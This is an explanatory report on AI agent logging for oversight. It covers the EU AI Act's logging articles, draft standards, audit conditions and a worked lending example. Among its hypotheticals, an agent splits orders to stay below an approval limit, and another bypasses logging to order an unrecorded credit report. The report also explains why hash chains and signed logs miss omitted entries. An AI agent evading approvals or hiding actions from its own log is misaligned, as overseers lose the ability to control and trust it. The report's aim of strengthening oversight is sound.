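# Will Required Logs of AI Agent Activity Be Usable for Oversight?

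## What an AI agent's log contains and what makes it usable

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses each step. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the step by passing it to a tool such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. An agent may therefore send a mistaken payment before anyone reviews it, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice.

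Laws and standards are beginning to require automatic records of what AI systems do. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging. Agents seem well suited to this requirement because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers can design them to record their own activity in detail. This may make their conduct easier to follow than a human employee's. It is much less clear whether the people who oversee agents will read these records or be able to use them.

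### One run, line by line

Suppose an employee called Keller tells a company's purchasing agent to replace a broken projector. The agent searches a catalogue, hands the payment to a second agent, and a manager called Osei approves it. The run is invented, and a simplified log of it might look like this:

| Step | Line in the log |
|---|---|
| Request | 09:14:02, session S-81, user Keller, prompt "Replace the projector in room 4, under €900" |
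| Reasoning | 09:14:05, session S-81, thought "Check approved suppliers first, then compare prices" |
| Tool call | 09:14:06, session S-81, call C-1, tool catalogue_search, arguments: projector, maximum €900 |
| Tool result | 09:14:08, session S-81, call C-1, three items found, cheapest €640 |
| Delegation | 09:14:15, session S-82, parent S-81, caller purchasing-agent, callee payment-agent, task "Pay €640 to supplier 17" |
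| Human approval | 09:31:40, session S-82, approver Osei, decision: approved, amount €640 |
| Result | 09:31:44, session S-82, status: completed, order PO-5521 |

The session number shows which run each line belongs to. The call number matches the search to its result. The parent number on session S-82 links the payment agent to the purchasing agent, and through it to Keller.

Published formats have a similar structure. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide a conversation identifier and common names for events such as starting an agent or using a tool. For handovers between agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the identity of both agents, the task, the permissions in force, the outcome and the identifier of the calling task.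 *Agentic process evidence* (2026), by Kainan and Hershman of the software vendor JFrog, proposes a session log that records the prompt, the model's thought, the tool call and the reply as separate events, each with its own identifier and time. This format requires the harness's name but makes the model's name optional, so a valid log could leave out which model was running.

The reasoning line in the table comes from the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, before or between its actions. The other lines belong to the action log, the automatic, time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, errors and approvals. Other parties' records can often confirm an action log, as the supplier's and the bank's entries for the €640 can here. No outside party has its own record of the model's reasoning, and whether the trace reflects what actually drove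 the model's choice is a separate and difficult question.

Access to a model's reasoning also differs. Kainan and Hershman describe a modern harness as recording a run in full, including the chain of thought, but a harness can record only the text that the model's developer releases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives businesses that build on them a summary of the reasoning, never the raw text, and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. A company running its purchasing agent on such a model with that default could log every action the agent took and still have no record of its reasoning.

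### Keeping records and reporting them

A record-keeping duty requires a company to store records and hand them over on request. Keller's employer, for example, would keep the projector lines on its own servers and hand them over if an auditor demanded them. A reporting duty requires a company to send records to an authority or a central database without being asked, so the employer might have to send a record of every agent payment by the end of the day.

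Record-keeping is cheaper and exposes less private information, but the overseer must find out that something went wrong and work out whose records to request. Reporting removes that obstacle and lets an authority compare many companies at once. But it requires every company to describe the same event in the same way, and it sends all the data to an authority that may lack the staff to review it. Article 12 is a record-keeping duty. Financial regulators have long experience with reporting duties.

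### Six conditions for a usable log

A log is usable for oversight if it meets six conditions. Each condition comes with an example from the projector run of a log that fails it.

1. Captured: the system wrote the event down when it happened, with the details an overseer will need. A log fails if it contains the catalogue search but neither the search terms nor the results.
2. Accurate and complete: the entries match what happened, and nothing relevant is missing between them. A log fails if it contains the approved payment of €640 but omits an earlier attempt to pay €1,150, which a spending rule blocked.
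3. Linkable: an overseer can join the record to other records of the same events. A log fails if the payment agent's entry carries no identifier that leads back to the purchasing agent or to Keller.
4. Obtainable: the overseer can get hold of the record. A log fails if the payment agent belongs to an outside firm whose contract gives nobody else a right to see its files.
5. Examined: a person, or a program that alerts a person, looks at the record. A log fails if the company stores it for six months and then deletes it unopened.
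6. Able to lead to action: what the examiner finds reaches somebody with the power to respond. A log fails if a reviewer notices the agent splitting orders to stay below the approval limit, and nobody who receives the reviewer's note can change or stop the agent.

Common practice already captures too little. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to record the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also recorded only if developers opt in. Under those defaults, the projector log would show that the agent searched a catalogue and when, but not the €900 limit or the three items found. Storage costs and privacy law are among the good reasons for these defaults. The same document suggests keeping the content in a separate store with its own access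 controls, but a company has to choose that arrangement in advance.

Speed is a weaker reason for not keeping full records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a checkpoint that intercepts each tool call, tests it against policy and writes a full record before the call goes through. The checkpoint added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

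The same work explains how one missing detail can prevent an auditor from checking a rule, however many other events the log contains. An auditor who applies the rule "payments over €500 need a manager's prior approval" to a log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log leaves the point undecidable. If the log format has no field for approvals, the result is undecidable for every payment over €500. Even if the format has that field, when the approval line is missing from one run, the auditor cannot tell whether Osei never approved the payment or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they treat the problem as open.

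Links between records tend to break when one agent hands work to another. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) work through a flight booking in which a second agent charges a user's card $847. That agent can prove its own identity to the payment service, but its credentials do not carry the chain of instructions back to the user. The charge therefore passes every formal check, but nobody can trace it to a person. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify this figure with "if representative", which seems right for a survey of this kind, though the direction of the result fits their analysis. Records are also less usable when they lack a link to the outcome. Kainan and Hershman use the phrase "only a pile of logs"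 for a transcript that never names what it affected.

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for an auditable agent, covering recorded actions, context, checkable rules, responsibility and protection against alteration. All five are properties of the record, so a log could meet them all without anyone ever reading it. Obtaining the log, examining it and acting on it must therefore count as separate conditions. These depend on contracts, budgets and legal powers, which better logging software does little to supply.

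### Who looks at a log, and for what

An overseer is anyone with a duty or right to check an agent's conduct. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Either may be an overseer, through its engineers or operating staff. An auditor, a public authority or a court may also be one. These overseers use the log to answer different questions.

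The deployer's staff supervise agents while they run and need to know whether to stop one. At 09:31, Osei has one payment to judge and perhaps a dozen more waiting, so a full transcript would get in the way. Surapani and colleagues argue that the approver should see the operation, its details and the sources that influenced it. They also warn that too many of these prompts lead people to approve them mechanically. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate categories.

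Auditors and supervisory authorities carry out routine inspections. They check whether the agent generally follows its rules, which a single run cannot show. They need many records in one format, a defensible way to sample them, and the version of each rule that applied at the time.

After harm occurs, an investigator from the provider, the deployer or an authority wants to know what happened in a particular case and why. The blocked first attempt, the error message and the exact model version all become important, and it is reasonable to spend an hour on one run.

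A court needs proof of who authorised the act, and a record that is reliable enough to settle a dispute. Tamper-evident storage helps with part of this by exposing later changes to a log. Surapani and colleagues say existing methods can prove that the holder of a digital key signed an approval, but they regard proving that the person understood and intended the consequence as an unsolved problem. Osei's signature would establish that Osei's key approved €640, but not that Osei knew which supplier would receive the money.

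People affected by an agent's action also have an interest in the log, even where they have no right to inspect all of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving them a view limited to the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. Auditors would see policy versions, permissions and overrides, and developers would see the detailed sequence of steps and errors. One store of records could supply all of these views if it were designed to.

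### How much there is to read

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, with 50 steps per task and 300 words of record per step. That produces 150 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day covers 90,000 words, so the operator would need about 1,670 readers to keep up. Those readers would have no time to check an entry against a bank statement.

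Reading everything would be impractical even if these assumptions were well off. At 30 words per step, the operator would still need about 167 readers. Steps could also be longer than assumed, since *Governing AI Agents* cites earlier work suggesting that agents' reasoning is getting longer, with thousands of words per action. At 3,000 words per step, the operator would need more than 16,000 readers.

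Reading a random sample of tasks would catch few failures. Each task in the example runs to 15,000 words and takes an hour to read, so a team of ten can read 60 a day, or 0.6% of the total. If one task in a thousand goes wrong, ten go wrong every day, and the team would find one of them about every 17 days. An investigator who already knows which task to open needs only an hour to read it. The logs' usefulness therefore depends heavily on how people find the right records, and software, including other AI models, can do some of the searching.

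Two expectations about agent logs follow from these numbers. One is that operators will store the logs to comply with the rules but rarely read them. An operator can meet a storage requirement by paying for disks, while reading the logs means paying staff and finding problems that the operator must then deal with. If this happens, the records will probably also be of poor quality, because errors in data tend to remain until someone tries to use it.

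The other expectation is that a searchable archive is valuable even if nobody ever opens most of it. Kainan and Hershman describe how someone who discovers that a tool was compromised could search the archive for every session that used it, then identify the software those sessions changed. Millions of irrelevant lines would not impair this search, but it could miss an important session if a single identifier were missing. They present this as a design and report no results from its use. Financial regulators have collected transaction records in bulk for years, and there are measurements of the quality of some of those records and how often anyone uses them.

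## The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest duties fall on systems it classes as high-risk, and five of its articles cover their logs. Together, these articles require a system to record events, and they require companies to keep the records, monitor the system and give an authority access on request. No company has to comply with these articles yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

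### From recording to access

Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and sends interview invitations. The Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use, so all five articles would apply to this agent.

Article 12 concerns the design of the system. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Notes that a recruiter types up afterwards would not count. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

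- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose;
- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's continuing check on a system after its release;
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation.

For the recruitment agent, relevant events would plausibly include a change of language model, a failed search of the applicant database and a recruiter's decision to overrule a ranking. The provider has to identify these events itself, because Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera network that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data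 that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include input data from searches that found no match, so an investigator might be unable to check whether the system had missed somebody.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. Where relevant, these must describe how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the recruitment agent writes "adj −0.2" beside an applicant's name, the employer needs the instructions to find out what the agent adjusted.

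Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires. Six months may be too short for the recruitment agent, because an applicant who learns of possible discrimination nine months after a rejection could find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The 2026 amendment allows the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises certain AI systems, to order an operator to retain data for longer, but this helps only if the Office acts before the log is deleted.

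The provider and the employer also have to keep only the logs that are "under their control". If the recruitment agent sends names to another firm's background-check service, that firm's records may be under the control of neither. Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with suppliers of models, tools and services on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. A careful provider could use that agreement to obtain the background-check firm's records. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

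Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If the employer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk, the employer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. Article 21 gives a competent authority access to the provider's logs on a reasoned request. It does not mention deployers, although Article 26 obliges them to cooperate with authorities. If the employer runs the agent on its own servers, the authority would have to rely on that general duty or on its wider powers of investigation to get the logs.

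None of the five articles requires anyone to send logs to an authority routinely. The Act does require reports of serious incidents, but that duty does not cover day-to-day logs.

### How the 2026 amendment changed the dates

The logging duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The amendment postponed three whole sections of the Act, which contain all five logging articles. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the Future of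 Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

The amendment did not change the wording of the logging duties. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little of their logs could also argue that the delay postponed the problem without fixing it.

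Other parts of the amendment do affect which systems will need logs. If a provider lawfully places one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until the design changes significantly. An agent released in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 12 for some time. Few agents keep the same design for long, but the recital explaining this rule does not settle whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

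Products may also get different rules. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where equivalent protection in product law can replace the Act's requirements, including those on logging. The European Union moved the AI rules for machinery into the machinery regulation, which the Commission must amend to reflect the AI Act's requirements, including log retention. A factory robot's logging duties will therefore come from machinery law.

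### Which agents need a log

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act does not mention AI agents by name. The Act classifies systems by what they are used for. Annex III covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It would include an agent that scores loan applicants or triages emergency calls.

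A listed system is exempt if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider must document this judgement and register the system. A system that profiles people is never exempt, and an agent that ranks job applicants almost certainly profiles them. Help Net Security considers the exemption hard to justify for any agent that calls tools and acts on the results, and that seems right.

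An agent can also be high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. An agent that only books service visits for a lift would probably not count, but one that decides when the lift must stop still would.

The Act's logging duty depends on how sensitive a system's use is, regardless of how much freedom the system has to act. A simple program that produces one score per loan applicant must have a log. Many common agents are outside both annexes, including the purchasing agent that bought Keller's projector and most agents that write software, do research or answer customers' questions. The Act doesn't require logs for these agents, even though they can lose money or delete important files. Help Net Security tells developers that their agent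 is "probably high-risk", which is true of its own examples but not of these agents.

A general-purpose agent can become a high-risk system after it is sold. An employer that sets an ordinary office agent to screen job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to ensure that logging is built in. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must supply information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Many vendors will have good reason to put this exclusion in their terms, and the employer would then have to build the logging without their help.

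### Purposes instead of fields

Except for biometric identification, the Act does not specify which fields a log must contain or what file format it must use. It does not mention reasoning traces. One could argue that a trace in which the recruitment agent marks down applicants over fifty is an event relevant to identifying a risk. A provider could reply that the action log already records the rejections and that an authority can detect the pattern from them. The wording supports both positions. If the model's developer withholds the reasoning text, the provider can request it under Article 25 only on the ground that it needs the text to comply with the Act, and no provision establishes that need.

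There is a good case for defining logs by purpose instead of listing required fields. Article 12 applies to exam-marking software, medical devices and border checks as well as agents, and a list suited to all of them would be either very short or mostly irrelevant. A list can also become outdated. The four biometric fields suit a system that compares a face with a database, but they do not cover a tool call, a delegated task or a blocked payment. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before today's agents were in use, and a general list written then would probably have omitted these events too.

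The objection is that each provider will interpret the purposes differently. An authority that collects logs from twenty recruitment agents might find that each uses different field names and a different definition of an event. It could read each log but would struggle to compare them. Financial regulators have had the same problem, and it was expensive. Zhao (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle that claim or who should write them. If the agent writes its own record of the approval, the auditor is relying on the system under audit.

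Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible if the law sets the purposes of logging and a technical standard, which is easier to revise, sets the fields to record. The EU has taken this approach, so whether the logs are usable for oversight depends in large part on whether the standards contain the detail that the law omits.

### The draft logging standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cites in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow one are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, the two bodies had published one AI standard,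 on quality management, and the standard on logging was still in development.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and links it to Article 12. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division of work follows a 1991 agreement under which the international and European bodies avoid duplicating each other's work. Only the European document can provide the presumption of conformity.

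*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the international draft as it stood in December 2025. The draft calls for log entries during routine operation, during automated checks and when a person intervenes. The entries include error codes and severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, together with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. They would capture much of what the recruitment agent does when something visibly breaks, but a biased ranking that produces no error is harder to capture. The draft imposes no fixed schema, though its annex offers a sample data structure that providers may adapt. According to Zhao, the draft had been at the final-draft stage known as 50.20 since 28 August 2026.

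The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more closely tied to the law. It requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system's purpose calls for and then examine the hazards it has identified. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This would improve on the six-month minimum, although the provider still makes the initial judgement about hazards. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, lists a summary table of events to log, so providers should get at least a common list of event types, although they can still record different details about the same type of event.

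The draft's definition of an event may help with agents because it includes an expected change that does not happen. A provider that logged "approval expected, none received" would remove much of the doubt that Nian and colleagues found over missing approvals. Other parts of the draft reflect older kinds of system. For example, the events it lists include changes in temperature readings, in processor use and in whether a device is on or off.

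The draft defines traceability narrowly. The logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system operated as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An agent could meet both conditions and still make a bad decision about one applicant, and an account of how the system works in general may not explain that decision.

CEN opened the draft for comments and a vote, a stage called the enquiry, on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. On that schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin, minus the time the Commission takes to publish the reference. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allow AI standards to skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are held over for the next version. A national body that asked for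 fixed fields in 2026 could therefore have its request deferred until after the duties begin. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

More specific drafts exist outside this process. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum audit fields for agents and requires tamper-evident records, but it creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that the fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a payment.

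### The Act against the six conditions

| Condition | What the Act provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Automatic logging for three purposes | The provider chooses the fields in most cases |
| Accurate and complete | No express rule in the logging articles | No test for missing or false entries |
| Linkable | No general rule | No shared identifiers between systems or companies |
| Obtainable | Retention for at least six months, and access on a reasoned request | Records that neither provider nor deployer controls |
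| Examined | Monitoring by deployers and providers | No minimum frequency or amount of review |
| Able to lead to action | Duty to stop using a system that presents a risk, and to inform others | Depends on somebody noticing the risk |

An auditor can often check the accuracy of an unsigned log against a bank statement or another company's files, so Help Net Security's contributor, who is building a tool that signs log entries, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it unnoticed. Signing also proves less than its supporters suggest. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log passes every check and shows three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signature shows who signed the entries, but it cannot reveal an entry that the agent never wrote. It also cannot rule out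 that the company rewrote the whole log and signed it again, because no outside party holds an earlier fingerprint of the log to compare. Zhao cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits show, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The Act does not require a second log like this.

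Deployers must monitor the system, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how it performs in use, but neither duty specifies how much of the log anyone must read. An employer could watch a dashboard of error rates, never read the log of a single run, and plausibly argue that it was monitoring the agent as the instructions required. The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance could state how often providers should sample their logs, and it may affect how logs are used more than Article 12 does.

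Nian and colleagues' conditions all concern the log itself. The AI Act is vague about what the log should contain, but fairly definite about who must keep it, who may demand it and what a deployer must do if it finds a risk.

### Rules in China, Singapore and the United States

Elsewhere, most rules written for agents are voluntary. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose companion volume on agents makes auditability one of ten principles for managing their risks. It is not binding, and it describes governance mechanisms for agents as only beginning to emerge.

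In China, the AI safety framework from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, is guidance, and so are the recommendations of CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. The binding rule is in China's Cybersecurity Law, which is older and more general. It requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the AI Act. Those logs record the operation of a network and don't have to include an explanation of what an agent decided. Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026.

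The United States has no federal statute that imposes a general logging duty on AI agents, but some state rules apply to particular users. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep the data that automated decision systems use and produce in hiring and other personnel decisions. Employers must keep this data for four years, compared with a minimum of six months under the EU AI Act. However, the regulations do not require the software to record its steps, so an agent's tool calls could go unlogged.

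## A lending agent and the questions its log must answer

In the United States, a lender must explain its decision to each person it refuses consumer credit. If agents handled the application, their log is the obvious place to find the reasons. Credit is therefore a good test of whether logs are usable, because the law specifies what the lender must explain.

### The duty to give reasons

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule. It requires reasons that "relate to and accurately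 describe the factors actually considered or scored". "Length of residence" is specific enough, even if the notice doesn't add that the period was too short. A statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not, according to the text of the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

The reasons in a lender's notice also depend on who made the decision. If a person made it, the reasons must come from the factors that person reviewed. If a scoring system put the applicant in a grey band and a person then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that doesn't know whether a person reviewed the case cannot be sure its notice is accurate.

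The CFPB's Regulation B also requires lenders to keep for 25 months the recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application. That is more than four times the EU AI Act's minimum for keeping logs.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the duty to AI. Under the circular, lenders could pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms only if those reasons were specific and accurate. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

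The duty to give reasons remains. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. An amendment to Regulation B took effect in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concerns that duty. However, the CFPB said in its withdrawal notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, so an inaccurate notice is now more likely to lead to a private lawsuit than to federal action.

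### Why ordinary logs were not enough

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that carry out "know your customer" checks on applicants for a US consumer credit product. These checks establish who an applicant is and whether the lender can accept them. One agent, the orchestrator, coordinates four others that verify identity documents, retrieve credit bureau data, check which bank-payment rules apply and decide whether the applicant needs further identity checks. The orchestrator then recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person, and gives reasons.

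The lender's earlier process combined fixed rules with staff review. It handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and people dealt with the rest within a week.

The agent's first version logged its tool calls well enough for engineers to fix faults. But the entries lacked the case number from the lender's main records, so an auditor who started with a rejected applicant could not reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the rejection.

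The team therefore included the case number in every tool call. It also treated the messages between agents, instead of the model calls, as the main evidence. When a single model makes a decision, one call contains all the input and output. In this system, one agent fetched documents, another drew conclusions from them, and the orchestrator combined the results. An auditor needed to know which document had contributed which factor to the outcome, and the agents passed that information in their messages.

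After the change, internal auditors could reconstruct the tool calls in any case from its number. The work of looking up a case depended on the number of events in it and did not grow with the archive. But the existing tools had no place for a case number, so the team had to change and retest each one.

Internal auditors also found a failure that the system's monitoring had missed. Compliance staff had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but nobody had yet approved the new policy for the agents' document store, so the agents kept retrieving the old policy and running the check. Nothing looked like an error because the agents were following the document they had. The system now records the document, version and time of each policy lookup. The order of events is unclear because Guda and colleagues blame the approval step for the delay in one passage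 and describe it as part of the remedy in another.

This is encouraging evidence, because auditors obtained the logs, examined them and got the system changed. But it is limited, because Guda and colleagues helped to deploy the system they assess and do not report how many cases the auditors tested, and the lender's records are confidential. A log organised by case would also omit about one applicant in nine, who had only one working contact channel, could not complete two-factor authentication and never entered the automated process.

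### One refusal in ten lines

Suppose an applicant named Rivera asks a lender for $6,000, and a group of agents refuses the loan. Every line of the invented log below carries the case number L-204, which is the repair that Guda and colleagues describe.

| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Application received from Rivera, $6,000 |
| 2 | 14:02:12 | Orchestrator to bureau agent: get a credit report |
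| 3 | 14:02:12 | Credit check approved, account svc-lending |
| 4 | 14:02:15 | Bureau agent calls the credit bureau, report received, score 691 |
| 5 | 14:02:21 | Assessment agent to orchestrator: provisional result, approve |
| 6 | 14:02:23 | Policy agent retrieves document POL-12, version 7 |
| 7 | 14:02:24 | Policy agent to assessment agent: POL-12 requires 12 months with current employer |
| 8 | 14:02:29 | Assessment agent to orchestrator: refuse, employed 7 months, source POL-12 |
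| 9 | 14:02:38 | Review complete, account credit-ops, refusal confirmed |
| 10 | 14:02:41 | Refusal recorded, reason for notice: "length of employment" |

An auditor might ask four questions about it:

| Question | Answerable from the log? | Why | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the credit check? | No | All the lender's agents share the account in line 3, and the line does not specify the report | An approval that identifies the person or rule, the applicant and the report |
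| Which document changed the outcome? | Yes | The result changed from approve to refuse after POL-12 arrived | Lines 5 to 8 are enough |
| Did a person review the refusal? | No | Line 9 gives only a team account | A login record for an individual reviewer |
| Is anything missing? | No | The line numbers have no gap, but the software numbers only the lines it writes | The credit bureau's own list of enquiries |

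The auditor can answer the question about the document only because the log includes the agents' messages. Without lines 5, 7 and 8, the log would show that somebody retrieved POL-12 and that the lender refused Rivera, but the auditor would have to guess at the connection. Even with those lines, the auditor would need the lender's policy records to check that version 7 was in force that day, and could not be sure that the stated factor drove the model's answer.

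The review in line 9 came nine seconds after the assessment agent's result. An attentive credit officer could confirm a clear rule in that time, but so could a script. If an officer did use judgement, the notice should reflect what the officer reviewed, but the log doesn't record what was on the screen. "Length of employment" may therefore be the wrong reason to give Rivera, even though the agents' part of the log supports it.

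### When a claim about an agent can be checked

Suppose the lender says that a person reviews every refusal. Zhao would call this claim auditable only if the lender specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A suitable version might be: "For every refusal between 1 and 31 October, a named credit officer approved the refusal of that applicant before the notice went out, as policy R-2, version 3, requires." The evidence would be the logs from the agents, the review system and the mailing company.

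The auditor can then judge the claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. A single refusal notice with no matching approval contradicts the claim if the review log is complete for the period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every refusal and that each one had an approval. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should identify the missing record. If the lender lost an hour of the review log in a storage failure, the auditor should report that loss as a separate record-keeping fault.

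This makes a claim much easier to disprove than to support. For agents, Zhao sets three conditions for supporting one.

Coverage means having evidence that no relevant action is missing from the records. Normally the agent's own software writes the log and nothing else records every action, so there is no independent record to check the log against. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, the lender ordered a single report on Rivera. In the other, an agent ordered a second report without permission and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so no method that relies on it alone can show an auditor which history is true.

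Authorisation must be bound to a call's arguments, the details that determine its effect. Line 3 approves only "credit check". A bound approval would identify Rivera, the bureau and the type of report, and a system outside the agents' control would record it. One approval can cover a defined batch, so a person doesn't have to click on every request.

The remaining condition is completeness, which means that every relevant event has an entry. A log can have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, and still be incomplete. Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as though integrity guaranteed completeness.

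Zhao's framework fits Rivera's case well, but nobody has tested it on a real audit. Its worked example uses constructed records, and the framework does not yet address privacy or chains of delegating agents. The proofs also assume that the independent party accurately records everything that passes through it.

### What a hash chain can detect

A hash function turns a piece of text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. In Rivera's log, it would work as follows, with H as the hash function:

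1. The software computes a fingerprint for line 1: h₁ = H(line 1).
2. It combines each new line with the previous fingerprint, so that h₂ = H(h₁, line 2), and so on up to h₁₀ = H(h₉, line 10).
3. An employee later changes "employed 7 months" in line 8 to "employed 5 months". An auditor recomputes the chain and gets a different h₈, and therefore a different h₉ and h₁₀. The edit is visible.
4. A more careful employee also replaces the stored h₈, h₉ and h₁₀ with new values. The altered chain is now consistent. If an outside party received the original h₁₀ on the day of the refusal, however, its copy no longer matches.
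5. Now suppose nobody edits anything, but at 14:02:18 the bureau agent orders a second credit report through a script that bypasses the logging software. No line exists for this event. The software computes h₅ from h₄ and line 5 as usual, and the outside party's h₁₀ matches.

The chain in step 5 is valid, but the log is incomplete. The credit bureau's records would reveal the missing entry because they would list two enquiries about Rivera. The auditor should compare the records in both directions. An enquiry with no matching log line suggests an omission, and a log line with no matching enquiry suggests an invented or failed call. The bureau's records help because the lender does not write them and cannot change them. Some financial regulators use the same principle when they require both parties to report a trade.

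A second record also has limits. The bureau could report that svc-lending ordered the extra report, but not whether an agent or an employee was using the account, or whether anyone reviewed the refusal. Zhao therefore recommends that each class of consequential action also be recorded by a second system, such as a payment gateway or a login server.

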